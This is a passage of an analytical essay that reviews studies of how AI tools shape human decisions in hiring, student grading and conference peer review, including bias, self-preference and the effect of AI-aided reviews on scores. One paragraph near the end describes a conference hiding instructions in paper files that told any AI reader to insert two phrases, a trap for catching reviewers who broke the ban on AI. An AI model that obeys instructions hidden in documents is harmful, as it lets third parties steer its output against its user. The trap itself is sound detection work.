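Low override rates can be defended. If the AI is nearly always right, checking everything wastes time, and a reviewer who second-guesses good output may make it worse. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates when a full check is worthwhile. Suppose that checking a draft completely takes 27 minutes, and that an error that gets through wastes 10 hours, or 600 minutes. The check is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5%, so below that a sensible reviewer signs without checking.

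The paper tested this reasoning on AI reviewers, not people. When the stated error rate was 2%, three in four reviewers checked nothing, as the formula recommends. But when the researchers said the rate was 3% and it was really 30%, the reviewers made about seven fewer checks per draft. Trusting a draft is sensible only if the estimated error rate is about right. The physicians who called their drafts safe were working with an error rate of 22%, and the simulation gave them no feedback that would show this.

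The result also depends on whether the calculation includes harm to the candidate. A manager who skips the check saves the 27 minutes, while the candidate bears most of the harm from a mistake. If losing a job offer is as bad as losing 200 hours, the threshold drops from 4.5% to about 0.2%, and few AI tools are reliable enough to go unchecked. Errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly. A tool that is wrong in 2% of all files might be wrong in 20% of those from people with unusual careers, and a manager who relies on the overall rate will skip checks where errors are most likely.

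A signer who never checks also cannot notice when the tool gets worse, for instance after an update. Fully checking a random one in twenty files would give a running estimate of how well the tool performs, for a twentieth of the work. With that estimate, leaving the other nineteen unchecked can be a considered decision, and may lead to better outcomes than a tired reading of all twenty. But the signer is then deciding once, for many people, to rely on the tool. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the signer has handed over real authority in the nineteen unread files, perhaps wisely, and keeps only the formal authority to overrule the tool.

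## AI summaries, rubrics and polished applications in hiring

Other people have usually settled much of a hiring decision before a manager signs the job offer. They have written the job requirements, cut hundreds of applicants to a handful, and condensed an hour-long interview into half a page of notes. AI now helps write the text at each of these stages. An employer could test its managers by planting errors in the final summaries, but even if the managers caught nearly all of them, the employer still might not know who decided what the summaries would cover.

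### From job description to offer

*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) draws on interviews conducted between September and December 2025 with 22 American recruiting professionals who use generative AI. The paper divides hiring into five stages: designing the job, finding candidates, screening, interviewing and making an offer. Participants described AI output at each of the first four.

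| Stage | What the AI produced | What some recruiters did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the job | Profile of the ideal candidate, job description, interview questions, scoring rubric | Used it with little further work |
| Finding candidates | Search queries, messages to candidates | Sent messages without reading them over |
| Screening | Résumé summaries, percentage matches, filtered lists | Moved approved candidates on "almost blindly" |
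| Interviewing | Transcripts, summaries of answers | Put summaries into scorecards or the hiring manager's file |

At the fifth stage, the hiring manager chooses whom to offer the job, with these texts as part of the evidence.

Participants overwhelmingly felt that they were in control. One director of recruitment said his company doesn't use AI for any "real decisions in hiring", but he also described having Google's Gemini transcribe a conversation with the hiring manager, sort it into themes, and write the interview questions and the rubric. People signed off on the decisions at his company, but Gemini helped set the criteria by selecting and wording what to use from the hiring manager's comments. Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" of hiring.

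The same director recalled a rubric that his team had used without reviewing it. The recruiters didn't notice that the seventh item didn't belong, ranked candidates badly as a result, and asked him whether they should have asked candidates about that item.

A mistake in a rubric affects everyone who applies for the job, whereas a mistake in a summary affects only one candidate. One careful reading is enough to check a rubric for the whole vacancy, but its influence is hard to measure. All the candidates for a job face the same rubric, so comparing them can't show what effect it had. A randomised experiment has to use AI-written rubrics for some vacancies and not for others, which gives an employer that fills 60 posts a year only 60 cases, even if thousands of people apply. A more practical test is to have the hiring manager write a rubric before seeing the AI's, score the same recorded interviews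 with both, and see whether the top candidate changes.

Interview summaries reach the signer more directly. One participant asks an AI note-taker to summarise a candidate's answers and puts the result in the file for the hiring manager. He said it was "very uncommon" for anyone to review the full transcript. Another tells the AI what to summarise, such as the candidate's experience with large corporate clients, and copies the answer into a scorecard. This recruiter has some say over the contents, but the candidate's best answer may have been about something else. Either way, the hiring manager is in the position of the uninformed boss in Aghion and Tirole's model.

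One participant described recruiters who use AI to edit a candidate's résumé and make the person look more presentable. She said this backfires when the candidate doesn't match the résumé at the interview.

### What the recruiters' accounts leave open

These interviews are good evidence of where AI text enters hiring, but they can't show whether it changed who got the job. Surati and colleagues had no logs, no shortlists made without AI for comparison, and no data on how the recruits performed.

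One participant, a chief executive, didn't want to hire an applicant whom someone on her team already knew. ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, who did very well on take-home assessments, and the executive hired her. The executive took this as a sign that ChatGPT was unbiased. But the assessments alone might have changed her mind, and asking her can't establish whether they did.

The interviews also can't show how common any practice is. The researchers wrote to 560 people through LinkedIn, of whom 19 took part, and found three more participants in other ways. All of them had to have used generative AI in hiring. The remark about unread transcripts comes from one person. Three participants withheld details of their work because of company policy, and others may have played down habits that sound careless. For that reason the admissions deserve some weight, since a recruiter gains nothing by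 telling a researcher that she moves candidates on almost blindly. (She added that she still felt in control because she was "the responsible one", which is the signature test in a few words.)

### When the AI recommends candidates

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how biased AI recommendations affect people's choice of job candidates. The study had 528 participants in the United States and covered 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified. Two of these were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, so participants were in effect choosing which of the other four to leave out.

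Participants first chose candidates without AI, then with three sets of simulated AI recommendations, shown in random order. One set was balanced, one recommended only white or only non-white candidates, and one had a moderate bias based on how real language models had ranked résumés. The table shows the researchers' model estimates of how often participants picked two white candidates and one other.

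| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

When the AI was moderately biased, people made choices at rates that did not differ detectably from the AI's. They followed it slightly less only when the bias was severe.

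The participants were not professional recruiters, though an exploratory analysis found no sign that hiring experience made a difference. The design also made it easy to follow the AI, because the four candidates were equally good. Following a recommendation didn't mean choosing a worse candidate, so even a slight influence could settle the choice. The effect would probably be smaller if one candidate were clearly better, but many hiring decisions are close, as in the story of the two finalists.

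Wilson and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect by having some participants first take an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that measures how readily someone links, for example, race with status. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), bias dropped by 13% when people took this test first. The paper's evidence is weaker. In high-status jobs, participants who took the test first favoured Black and Hispanic candidates about 13 percentage points more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The analysis also pooled rounds with and without biased recommendations, so it suggests that the test made choices less stereotyped, not that it made people better at resisting the AI.

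Recognising the bias may help more. Some participants said afterwards that the recommendations had not been important to them. Their choices moved by only 4% on average when a severe bias matched a familiar stereotype, favouring white candidates for high-status jobs and other candidates for low-status ones. When the bias ran against the stereotype, their choices moved by 49%. The comparison is exploratory and relies on what people said after choosing, but it fits the idea that people discount a prejudice when they recognise it and miss it when they don't expect it.

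These results don't carry over directly to edits, because an explicit recommendation is a much stronger treatment. A screener short of time can follow a recommendation without reading any résumés, whereas an edited sentence is only one part of the file and doesn't say whom to choose. Edits may also help one candidate and hurt the next, while the simulated AI kept favoring the same group. Employers therefore can't use the 90% figure to estimate how often deleting a "probably" would change a hire, and the effect per case is likely to be much smaller.

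Edits could be harder to resist than the recommendations, which the participants could see and discount, because a committee can't discount an edit it doesn't know about.

The experiment applies more directly to the percentage matches and filtered lists the recruiters described. The match score is a recommendation, although one participant called it "a helpful tip".

### When applicants polish their own text

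The clearest evidence that light editing can change who gets hired predates ChatGPT. In June and July 2021, an online freelance marketplace randomly gave half of 480,948 new jobseekers a writing tool while they filled in the profile that served as their résumé. The tool underlined errors and suggested improvements to spelling, grammar and style, which jobseekers could accept or ignore. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports that jobseekers with the tool were 8% more likely to find work on the site (95% confidence interval 3% to 13%).

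That result measures counterfactual influence on real hires. Whether the influence improved decisions depends on why employers prefer well-written résumés. Van Inwegen and colleagues compare two explanations. The "clarity view" is that better writing helps employers see what an applicant can do. The "signaling view" is that good writing is itself evidence of ability, so a tool that improves everyone's writing misleads employers, who should later be disappointed with the people they hire.

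Employers did not appear disappointed with the workers who had the tool. Their private ratings averaged 8.84 out of ten for those workers and 8.835 for workers without it. The researchers conclude that their evidence favours the clarity view, which is plausible for a tool that fixed typing errors.

The ratings are a weak test, however. If the tool raised hiring by 8%, only about 7% of the hires in the group with the tool were extra. If employers had rated those extra workers a full point lower, the group's average would have fallen by only 0.07, less than the margin of error of about 0.1. Van Inwegen and colleagues calculate that they would probably have noticed if the extra workers were a fifth of a standard deviation worse, but that looks optimistic given how few there were. The experiment also couldn't measure how many jobs the extra hires took from other applicants. If they took many,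 the gain would shrink once everybody had the tool.

Language models go much further than that tool did, because they can write a tailored letter for someone who could never have written one. This makes the signaling view more worrying. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Galdin and Silbert of another marketplace, Freelancer.com. In that study, widespread AI use made written applications less informative and led employers to hire high-ability workers 19% less often. Applicants still differ in how much work they do, but an employer sees only the finished letter. In *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), people who had tailored their cover letters better before they had an AI tool spent longer editing its drafts.

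Some recruiters have begun to count polish against applicants. Participants in the study by Surati and colleagues called a close match with the job description, or words in bold type, a "yellow flag". Several relied instead on gut instinct and a sense of who would fit in. An applicant can therefore lose a job because of an edit that didn't change the meaning of the application, if the edit makes the reader suspect that AI wrote it.

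### When a model reads what a model wrote

AI screening tools may have the opposite bias. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models became common. They had several models write a new opening summary for each résumé from the rest of its text. Each model then saw only its own summary and the person's, and picked the stronger one.

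After the researchers controlled for measurable differences in writing quality, the larger models favoured their own summaries over people's by 67 to 82 percentage points. An 82-point gap means a model picks its own summary about 91% of the time and the person's about 9%. The preference persisted, though it was usually weaker, when the models only polished what the person had written. Three models also tended to choose their own version when human readers thought the person's was better.

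It is less clear that the models favoured their own summaries in particular. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own more often than not. A general preference for AI-written prose could explain much of the gap between the models' summaries and the human ones.

Both summaries in each comparison described the same person, so the model was not choosing between candidates. To estimate what might happen in hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated a shortlist. They took five people at a time and entered each of them twice, once with the original summary and once with the model's. The model then filled four interview slots from the ten résumés. Résumés with the model's own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. The simulation assumes that half the applicants use the same model as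 the employer, the other half use none, and no person reviews the list. The result is a reasonable warning about automatic screening, but it is not an estimate of what applicants now face.

Pagan and colleagues tested newer models and gave them more of the application. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 candidates, and nine of those models scored them out of ten. When the scoring model was given only the letter, letters by the most favoured writing model scored 0.45 points above the average. When it was also given the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points. Strong and moderate candidates differed by 2.25 points on their CVs alone. In the worst combination of models, about two of 25 strong candidates lost their place because of the tool that wrote their letter.

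The writing tool matters much less when the rest of the file is included. The effect would still be unfair to those two candidates. The two small models that people can run free on a laptop did worst. The study included no letters written by people, so it can't show how someone who writes unaided would fare.

Employers can reduce the preference. When Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text, the gap fell from 79 to 30 points for one of Meta's Llama models, but only from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote cut the gap to 30 points or less for all three large models. But small models may show little preference because they are poor judges of writing, so an employer should check that the majority vote also picks good candidates before adopting it.

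### Evidence that AI can improve a shortlist

The case for AI in hiring rests partly on two field experiments at the recruitment platform micro1, reported in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025; formerly titled "Better Together"). The platform's AI system interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes, then writes a report that rates their skills and links to the transcript. A recruiter uses the report to choose finalists. A hiring manager who doesn't know how the recruiter chose them conducts the final interview and passes or fails each one.

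In the larger experiment, 34,493 people applied for a junior software job, but the final interview results compare only 70 finalists. Of those from the AI-assisted process, 19 of 35 (54%) passed, compared with 12 of 35 (34%) from ordinary résumé screening. The difference of 20 percentage points has a standard error of 11.8, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 43. If the process made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 15% of the time. Adjusting for résumé scores and other characteristics raises the estimate to 26 points, and chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time.

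The companion experiment is more convincing. All 1,108 candidates for four technical jobs had completed the AI interview, and the researchers randomised whether the recruiter could see the report. Among 140 finalists, 46% of those chosen with the report passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. The interval for this difference runs from about 1 to 34 percentage points, so the true benefit could be slight or large.

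The AI interview could also plausibly help because it can reveal skills that résumés overstate. In the larger experiment, 21% of the people who completed the interview got the lowest possible rating from the AI in a required skill they had listed on their résumé. An independent developer reviewed 60 of the interviews and agreed with 96% of the AI's judgments about whether a candidate had a skill. Recruiters who had the AI's reports chose people with weaker résumés but stronger demonstrated skills.

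These recruiters mostly didn't open the transcripts either. Here the habit went along with better shortlists, at least by the hiring manager's standard, though it looks like negligence in the interviews by Surati and colleagues. They gave up some real authority to the report, and doing so probably served them well.

There are several reasons not to generalise. Each recruiter worked either with the reports or without them, so a few better recruiters in the group with reports would look like a benefit of AI. Two of the four researchers have ties to micro1. The jobs were junior technical roles, where Aka and colleagues expect AI interviews to add the most. Passing an interview also doesn't show that someone will do the job well.

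In the larger experiment, three-quarters of the applicants invited to the AI interview never completed it, so the finalists may have been more motivated as well as better assessed. The researchers estimate that applicants spent about 53 hours for each hour that recruiters saved. They also cite an experiment by Avery and colleagues, which found that requiring an AI-assessed interview cut the share of people who continued their applications by about 53%, with the strongest effect among women and the most qualified.

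Evidence from after the hire is rarer. In their review of AI recruitment systems, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) report that AI interviews led to more offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention in a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel. Retention is closer than a pass mark to what an employer wants to know, but it doesn't measure the quality of the work.

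All of this concerns AI that collects new information about candidates. An assistant that polishes a manager's assessment adds no new information and, at best, makes the manager's evidence easier to understand.

### Polished notes and performance reviews

A search, though not an exhaustive one, found no experiment that randomly polished some interviewers' notes or managers' performance reviews with AI and then tracked the resulting decisions. Such an experiment would be the closest match to the story of the manager's "probably". The nearest result concerns the reviewing of research papers. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) found that reviewers who revised their text after AI feedback mostly elaborated on points or made them clearer. But they did the rewriting themselves, and nobody's job was at stake.

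Results from other settings suggest how large the missing experiment would have to be. In the experiment with recommendation letters, doubt lowered applicants' ratings for research competence by 0.35 points. If polishing deleted one doubt in four, roughly the rate for radiology sentences, the average rating of hedged assessments would rise by only about 0.09 points. Detecting that rise would take about 2,000 ratings with polishing and 2,000 without, assuming ratings have a standard deviation of one point.

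An employer can do better by first comparing the original and edited versions claim by claim, then testing only the assessments in which an edit removed a doubt. The expected difference is then the full 0.35 points, so about 130 ratings of each version are enough. The true effect in a company may be quite different, because its managers are not professors and its readers know one another's habits. But a large employer that has kept the original sentences could collect that many ratings.

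## AI help in grading student work and research papers

Teachers and peer reviewers give a score as well as a comment, so they record their decision separately from their explanation, which hiring managers rarely do. Researchers can therefore check whether AI help changed the score, the comment or both. At the largest research conferences, they can do this for tens of thousands of reviews.

### A draft comment after the grade

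*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) tested AI help that arrived only after grading. The Princeton study involved 11 teaching assistants and 88 students in an undergraduate machine-learning course. A teaching assistant graded a homework answer against the instructor's rubric and clicked "Done Grading". For about half of the answers, chosen at random, the software then displayed a draft comment, which OpenAI's o4-mini had written from the question, the model solution, the rubric and the student's answer. The teaching assistant could send the draft, edit it or ignore it. Comments were optional and had been rare in earlier years of the course. The same teaching assistant graded every answer to a given question, with and without drafts, so differences in how much teaching assistants comment can't explain the result.

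The assistants commented on 32% of answers (458 of 1,410) when drafts were available, 10.8 percentage points more than without drafts (95% confidence interval 8.6 to 13.0). So about a third of the comments on those answers would not have existed without the AI.

The course's instructors had asked for this order because they worried that the grading assistants would rely on the AI too much. The assistants settled on a grade before seeing any AI text, so the AI probably had little influence on grades. But it had a lot of influence on whether students got an explanation, which also matters because a student who learns where a proof went wrong may do better in the exam.

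For 3.9% of the answers with an AI draft, or about 55, graders said they would have given a lower grade after reading the draft. Several told interviewers that they had missed errors until they read the drafts, and one had rechecked the answer and found that it was wrong. Mahinpei and colleagues did not compare final grades. If some graders did lower a grade, a student whose answer came with a draft could have lost marks for a mistake that went unnoticed in another student's answer. A department that uses such a tool should log every grade that changes after the draft appears.

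The extra comments don't seem to have been filler. Three course experts compared 105 pairs of comments on answers with the same score, without knowing which came from the condition with drafts. They preferred the comment from that condition in 65 pairs, nearly always because it was more specific, and the other comment in 4. Most of these preferences were mild. Students rated the comments about equally useful, at 3.48 out of five with drafts and 3.47 without.

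When a draft was available, the assistants used it in 54% of their comments. Graduate students used drafts in 82% of their comments and undergraduates in 41%. The graduate students also stayed closer to the drafts' wording, yet they rated the drafts less helpful than the undergraduates did. Heavy use of a tool is therefore weak evidence that people think highly of it. Assistants spent about 11 seconds longer on the comment stage when they had a draft to read, and by the last homework they used drafts in only 34% of their comments. One said they had stopped reading the drafts near the end of term as work piled up.

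The experiment covered a single course and compared AI drafts only with no drafts. A reminder to comment or a generic template might have produced some of the same increase. But several teaching assistants saved good drafts and adapted them for other students who had made the same mistake. Some of those students may have been in the condition without drafts, in which case the true effect is larger than 10.8 points.

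### A suggested score before the grade

Showing teachers an AI's score before they have chosen their own is riskier. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos tested this with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, according to EducationHQ. Each teacher saw a piece of student work with a suggested score, which the researchers attributed either to an AI system or to another teacher. According to PsyPost, the suggested score was five out of ten and was always wrong, because the work scored either eight or two on an objective checklist, depending on the version. The researchers then measured how far each teacher's final grade was from the correct one.

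When the work deserved an eight, a teacher who accepted the suggested five would have been three points off, whether the suggestion was attributed to a colleague or to AI. With a colleague's suggestion, teachers' final grades were an average of 1.384 points from the fair grade, according to figures that Silicon Canals took from the paper's table. Attributing the same score to AI added 0.300 points, an increase of 22%. If no teacher went above the fair grade, the average final grade was about 6.6 after a colleague's suggestion and 6.3 after the AI's. So the teachers corrected a little over half of the colleague's error and a little under half of the AI's.

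This fits the idea that people question a machine less than a colleague, but the result from the other version of the test doesn't. When the work deserved only two, the average distance was larger, at 1.930 points after a colleague's suggestion, and the AI label slightly reduced it. Silicon Canals suggests that teachers tend to mark upwards whatever the label, which moves them towards the right answer when a suggestion is too harsh and away from it when it is too generous. If so, teachers are less likely to resist an overgenerous grading tool than a harsh one, although students will appeal against harsh errors.

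Neither comparison shows how much a suggested score changes a grade, because every teacher saw one, and some would have misjudged the work even without a suggestion. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, in the AEA RCT Registry, describes an experiment that includes the missing comparison. Schoolteachers grade short examples with no AI input, with an AI score, or with the same score and a brief explanation. The explanation is worth testing separately because it could help a teacher spot a mistake or make a mistaken score more convincing.

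The Greek teachers also had an advantage that most graders lack, because they could in principle have worked out the correct grade. An essay on the causes of a war has no correct grade, so a teacher who changes an AI's 58 to a 61 has nothing to check the result against, and would probably never learn that they would have given the essay a 67 on their own. It may help to record a grade before seeing the AI's, as the experts in the EduPanel study did.

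### Where the suggested score comes from

If teachers adjust their grades part of the way towards an AI tool's suggestions, a school needs to know whether the tool tends to grade too high or too low. That varies with the subject and with the instructions the tool is given.

Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* reports a test of 50 undergraduate bioscience essays in which two versions of ChatGPT usually gave higher average marks than people did. For one essay the gap was 40 marks out of 100. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), AI gave lower marks than people did, averaging 52.4 on a set of essays to which human markers gave an average of 66.3. Giving the AI the marking scheme raised its average by only 1.2 marks, but giving it five essays that people had already marked raised it to 64.0.

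The last figure may not indicate success. The human markers agreed poorly with one another, so the AI had no firm ranking of the essays to reproduce. An AI that has seen five marked examples can learn that most essays get something in the sixties, and then match the human average without telling good essays from weak ones. The AI's marks were indeed more tightly bunched than the human ones. A teacher who started from such marks would tend to give everyone a similar grade, and comparing only the averages would not reveal the problem.

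Whoever writes the prompt for an AI grader sets part of the grading policy, because the prompt affects the marks. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026), six recent model configurations graded about 28 discrete mathematics exams, once with strict instructions and once with instructions to give credit for partly correct reasoning. The lenient prompt brought every model's marks closer to the human ones. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error in the total score fell from 12.7 points to 8.0. But the correlation between its totals and the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34, so it did worse at telling stronger students from weaker ones. Sapkota and Murshed added the lenient prompt after noticing that the strict one was too harsh, so its advantage may be smaller on a new exam.

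Even a small average error can matter at a grade boundary. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), the AI marked handwritten exams out of 20 and averaged 0.68 marks more than the human grader. On most exams the two graders agreed closely, differing by no more than about two marks, but a two-mark difference was enough to move a student into a different grade category.

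AI markers can also reward the wrong things. A report from the University of Cambridge found that the systems it tested gave higher marks for longer essays, a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences, which often have little to do with academic quality. It recommends that a person always decide the final mark and suggests using AI as a "second pair of eyes", with another person reading the essay if the two marks differ widely. This again puts the AI after the human judgment, so a person still has to mark every essay and the department loses most of the time savings it hoped for.

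Teachers may trust the rubrics an AI writes more than the scores it gives. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 19 teachers in Washington State used a grading platform in 33 classrooms. In the typical classroom, the AI scored 92% of the work that students submitted. Teachers distrusted those scores. One found that the tool had marked some students out of 20 on a test that was out of 10, and another complained that it deducted points for things that weren't in the rubric. Yet of the 13 teachers who returned surveys, more than 60% could use the rubrics the AI had written. Most made minor changes, and none made major ones.

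The rubrics may simply have been good. But a rubric that gives too much weight to presentation looks reasonable, so the error is harder to spot than a score out of the wrong total. The recruiters who used an AI-written rubric without noticing a misplaced item had the same difficulty.

### Feedback to reviewers who had already judged

Peer review involves more people in each decision than grading student work does. At a large machine-learning conference, about four researchers each review and score a paper. A more senior researcher, the *area chair*, then weighs the reviews and writes a *metareview* recommending acceptance or rejection.

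Thakkar and colleagues ran their trial at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, an AI system could privately send the reviewer suggestions about vague criticisms, apparent misunderstandings or rude remarks. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed out that the paper already had results for one Llama model, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about a newer version and a particular dataset.

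Reviewers who received AI suggestions revised their reviews nearly three times as often as the control group, whose rate was 9.4%, so the AI prompted most of the revisions. When two researchers compared 100 original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, they preferred the revised one 89% of the time. This figure overstates the typical benefit, because the sample came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions they received.

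Before the authors replied, only 8.1% of reviewers in the feedback group and 7.5% in the control group changed at least one score, and the average change did not differ significantly. This is to be expected, because the reviewers had already chosen their scores, the AI didn't see those scores, and its instructions were to sharpen existing points without adding new ones. Together with the similar acceptance rates, this is good evidence that AI help with wording can make a judgment clearer while leaving it mostly unchanged, provided that the person judges first. It doesn't show what happens when a reviewer asks an AI for a list of weaknesses before forming a view.

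Clearer reviews did lead to longer discussions, which could affect decisions. Authors wrote 6% longer replies to reviewers in the feedback group, and those reviewers also wrote more in return. If an author gives a better answer because the question was clearer, and the reviewer then raises the score, the AI has influenced the outcome, but through the discussion that is supposed to inform scores in peer review.

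### Reviews that people chose to write with AI

Most reviewers who use AI do so on their own initiative, and several groups have used software to identify AI-assisted reviews and compare them with the rest. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) summarises an early study of ICLR by Latona and colleagues, which found that at least 15.8% of reviews were AI-assisted. These reviews gave scores about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same paper and raised the probability of acceptance by 3.1%.

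*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) examined reviews from the 2024 and 2025 conferences. It estimated from word frequencies how much of each review an AI wrote, and counted a review as AI-aided if the estimate was above 15%. The study found 10,945 papers that had at least one AI-aided review and one without detected AI use. On a ten-point scale, the AI-aided reviews gave higher scores than the others, by 0.24 points for papers written without AI and 0.34 points for papers written with it. Sharma and colleagues attribute the larger gap mainly to paper quality. Papers that relied on AI were more often weak, and AI-aided reviews were more lenient towards weak papers, by 0.4 to 0.5 points for the weakest group, but hardly at all towards good ones.

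AI-aided reviews also matched the final decision less often than human ones did (73.8% versus 77.7%). A review counted as matching if it scored an accepted paper above 5 or a rejected paper at 5 or below. Sharma and colleagues take the gap as a sign that human reviews have more influence on decisions.

The lower match rate between AI-aided reviews and conference decisions may have a simpler explanation. Conferences reject most papers, so any reviewer who is generous to weak ones will often disagree with the result. Among papers that another reviewer had scored 5, 91.6% of the AI-aided reviews that didn't match the decision recommended accepting a paper the conference rejected. Most reviews were also written without detected AI help, so a decision that follows the majority will tend to side with them. The lower match rate shows that area chairs didn't simply follow the AI-aided scores, but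 not that they ignored those reviews or that their decisions were right.

Abdulhai and colleagues, whose essay experiments appeared earlier, also studied peer reviews from ICLR 2026, 21% of which a detector called Pangram classified as AI-generated. They chose about 9,000 papers that each had one review by a person and one that the detector attributed entirely to AI. They report in their abstract that the AI-generated reviews gave scores a full point higher on average, but the averages in their results section are 4.43 and 4.13, a gap of only 0.3, close to what Sharma and colleagues found.

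The reasons differed much more. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to mention clarity as a weakness and 32% more likely to comment on the relevance of the research. AI-generated reviews were 136% more likely to include comments on reproducibility and 84% more likely to include comments on whether a method would scale. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers. The human reviews focused more on novelty and clear presentation, while the model's reviews focused more on empirical rigour and technical implementation.

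A score can therefore stay almost the same while the reasons for it change. AI has more influence on these reviews than a gap of 0.3 points suggests, if influence is judged by who set the criteria. It is debatable whether this is bad. Machine-learning research could use more attention to reproducibility, and an author may learn something when one of four reviews raises unusual concerns. But if all four reviewers used the same model, what the conference rewards would have changed without anyone deciding that it should.

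### AI-generated and AI-aided reviews

Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o review papers by itself. On ICLR 2025 papers written without AI, its ratings were 1.6 points higher than the human ones, and it gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, regardless of what other reviewers thought of it. A reviewer who adopted such scores would do almost nothing to help a conference choose between papers.

The AI-aided reviews that people actually submitted were far less lenient, and they still distinguished better papers from worse ones. Even the reviews that Abdulhai and colleagues classed as entirely AI-generated had a gap of 0.3 points, compared with 1.6, though the comparison is rough because the models and years differ. Reviewers may have chosen some of these scores themselves, since a conference asks for the score in a separate box. A reviewer can decide that a paper deserves a 4 and have a model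 write three paragraphs to justify it. Other reviewers may ask the model for a verdict and lower it, or ask it to be critical from the start.

Detectors often labelled reviews as AI-written when a person had written them and used AI only for polish, according to a test by Saha and colleagues that Kim and colleagues cite. This may be true of some of the 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews that were labelled AI-written. If so, the reported 0.3-point gap combines the effect of having AI judge the paper with the effect of having it polish the wording, and the effect of having AI judge the paper could be larger than 0.3 points.

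Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers, but not between reviewers. People turn to AI when they are short of time or unsure of the subject. At ICLR, reviewers who used AI reported slightly less confidence in their reviews than other reviewers did. A hurried or uncertain reviewer may well avoid a harsh score with or without AI. That alone could produce a quarter-point gap, and data on voluntary use cannot fully settle whether it does.

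### A conference that randomised its rules

The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) offered a way around this problem by assigning some of its rules on AI at random. The stricter policy banned AI from reviewing. The permissive policy let reviewers use AI to understand a paper and the related work and to polish their own text, but not to ask it for strengths and weaknesses, an outline or a full review.

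Kim and colleagues took 16,877 papers whose authors had agreed to either policy on reviewers' use of AI, and randomly moved a tenth of them to the policy that banned it. The conference accepted 27.0% of those papers and 26.5% of the rest. Average scores on a six-point scale were 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 under the permissive policy. A second comparison randomised reviewers instead of papers. On 940 papers with reviews from both groups, reviewers allowed to use AI gave scores that averaged 0.002 points higher (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071).

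The permissive policy made reviews about 7% longer in the comparison of papers, and area chairs rated them slightly better. Adjusting for length removed about half of that advantage, so the chairs may have been rewarding length more than substance.

Allowing limited AI help, at a conference where many people will use it anyway, made no visible difference to the average paper's chances. The experiment is less informative about whether using AI changes a reviewer's score, because so many reviewers broke the rules. Some used AI despite the ban, and 36.5% of surveyed reviewers under the permissive policy admitted to using it in a way that policy prohibited, with many blaming their workload.

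To try to enforce the ban, the conference had hidden instructions in each paper's file that told any AI system reading it to include two particular phrases in its output. This trap caught 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers, and the organisers rejected 497 papers as a penalty. But the trap flagged only 1.5% of reviews under the ban and 2.9% under the permissive policy, where 91.5% of surveyed reviewers reported using AI. An organisation that counts only the violations it catches will greatly underestimate how much AI its people use.

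### How the results fit together

A rough calculation shows that ICML's near-zero result and ICLR's quarter-point gap can both be right. Pangram classed about 41% of reviews as AI-generated or mixed for the papers moved to the ban, and 63% for papers under the permissive policy. The policy therefore changed the character of about 22 reviews in every 100. From the averages and spreads that Kim and colleagues report, the 95% interval for the difference in scores extends to about 0.05 points in favour of the permissive policy. If the policy affected scores only through those 22 reviews, AI help could have added as much as

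0.05 / 0.22 ≈ 0.23 points

to each of them without contradicting the experiment. A quarter of a point on ICLR's scale from 1 to 10 is equivalent to about 0.14 on ICML's scale from 1 to 6, which is well within that limit.

The calculation depends on the detector. If the policy changed the behaviour of many more reviewers than Pangram suggests, as the survey answers imply, the limit is lower and could fall below 0.14. ICML permitted only modest uses, so even if every reviewer had obeyed the policy, the results would have provided little evidence about reviewers who let a model judge the paper.

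An average can also hide shifts that cancel out, as it did in the Dane County bail trial. The spread of scores gives some reassurance. If permission had pushed reviewers towards GPT-4o's bland ratings, scores would have bunched together, but their standard deviation was 0.72 under the permissive policy and 0.74 under the ban. Some papers could still have gained at the expense of others. The disagreement test described earlier could detect this if enough papers had two reviewers from each group.

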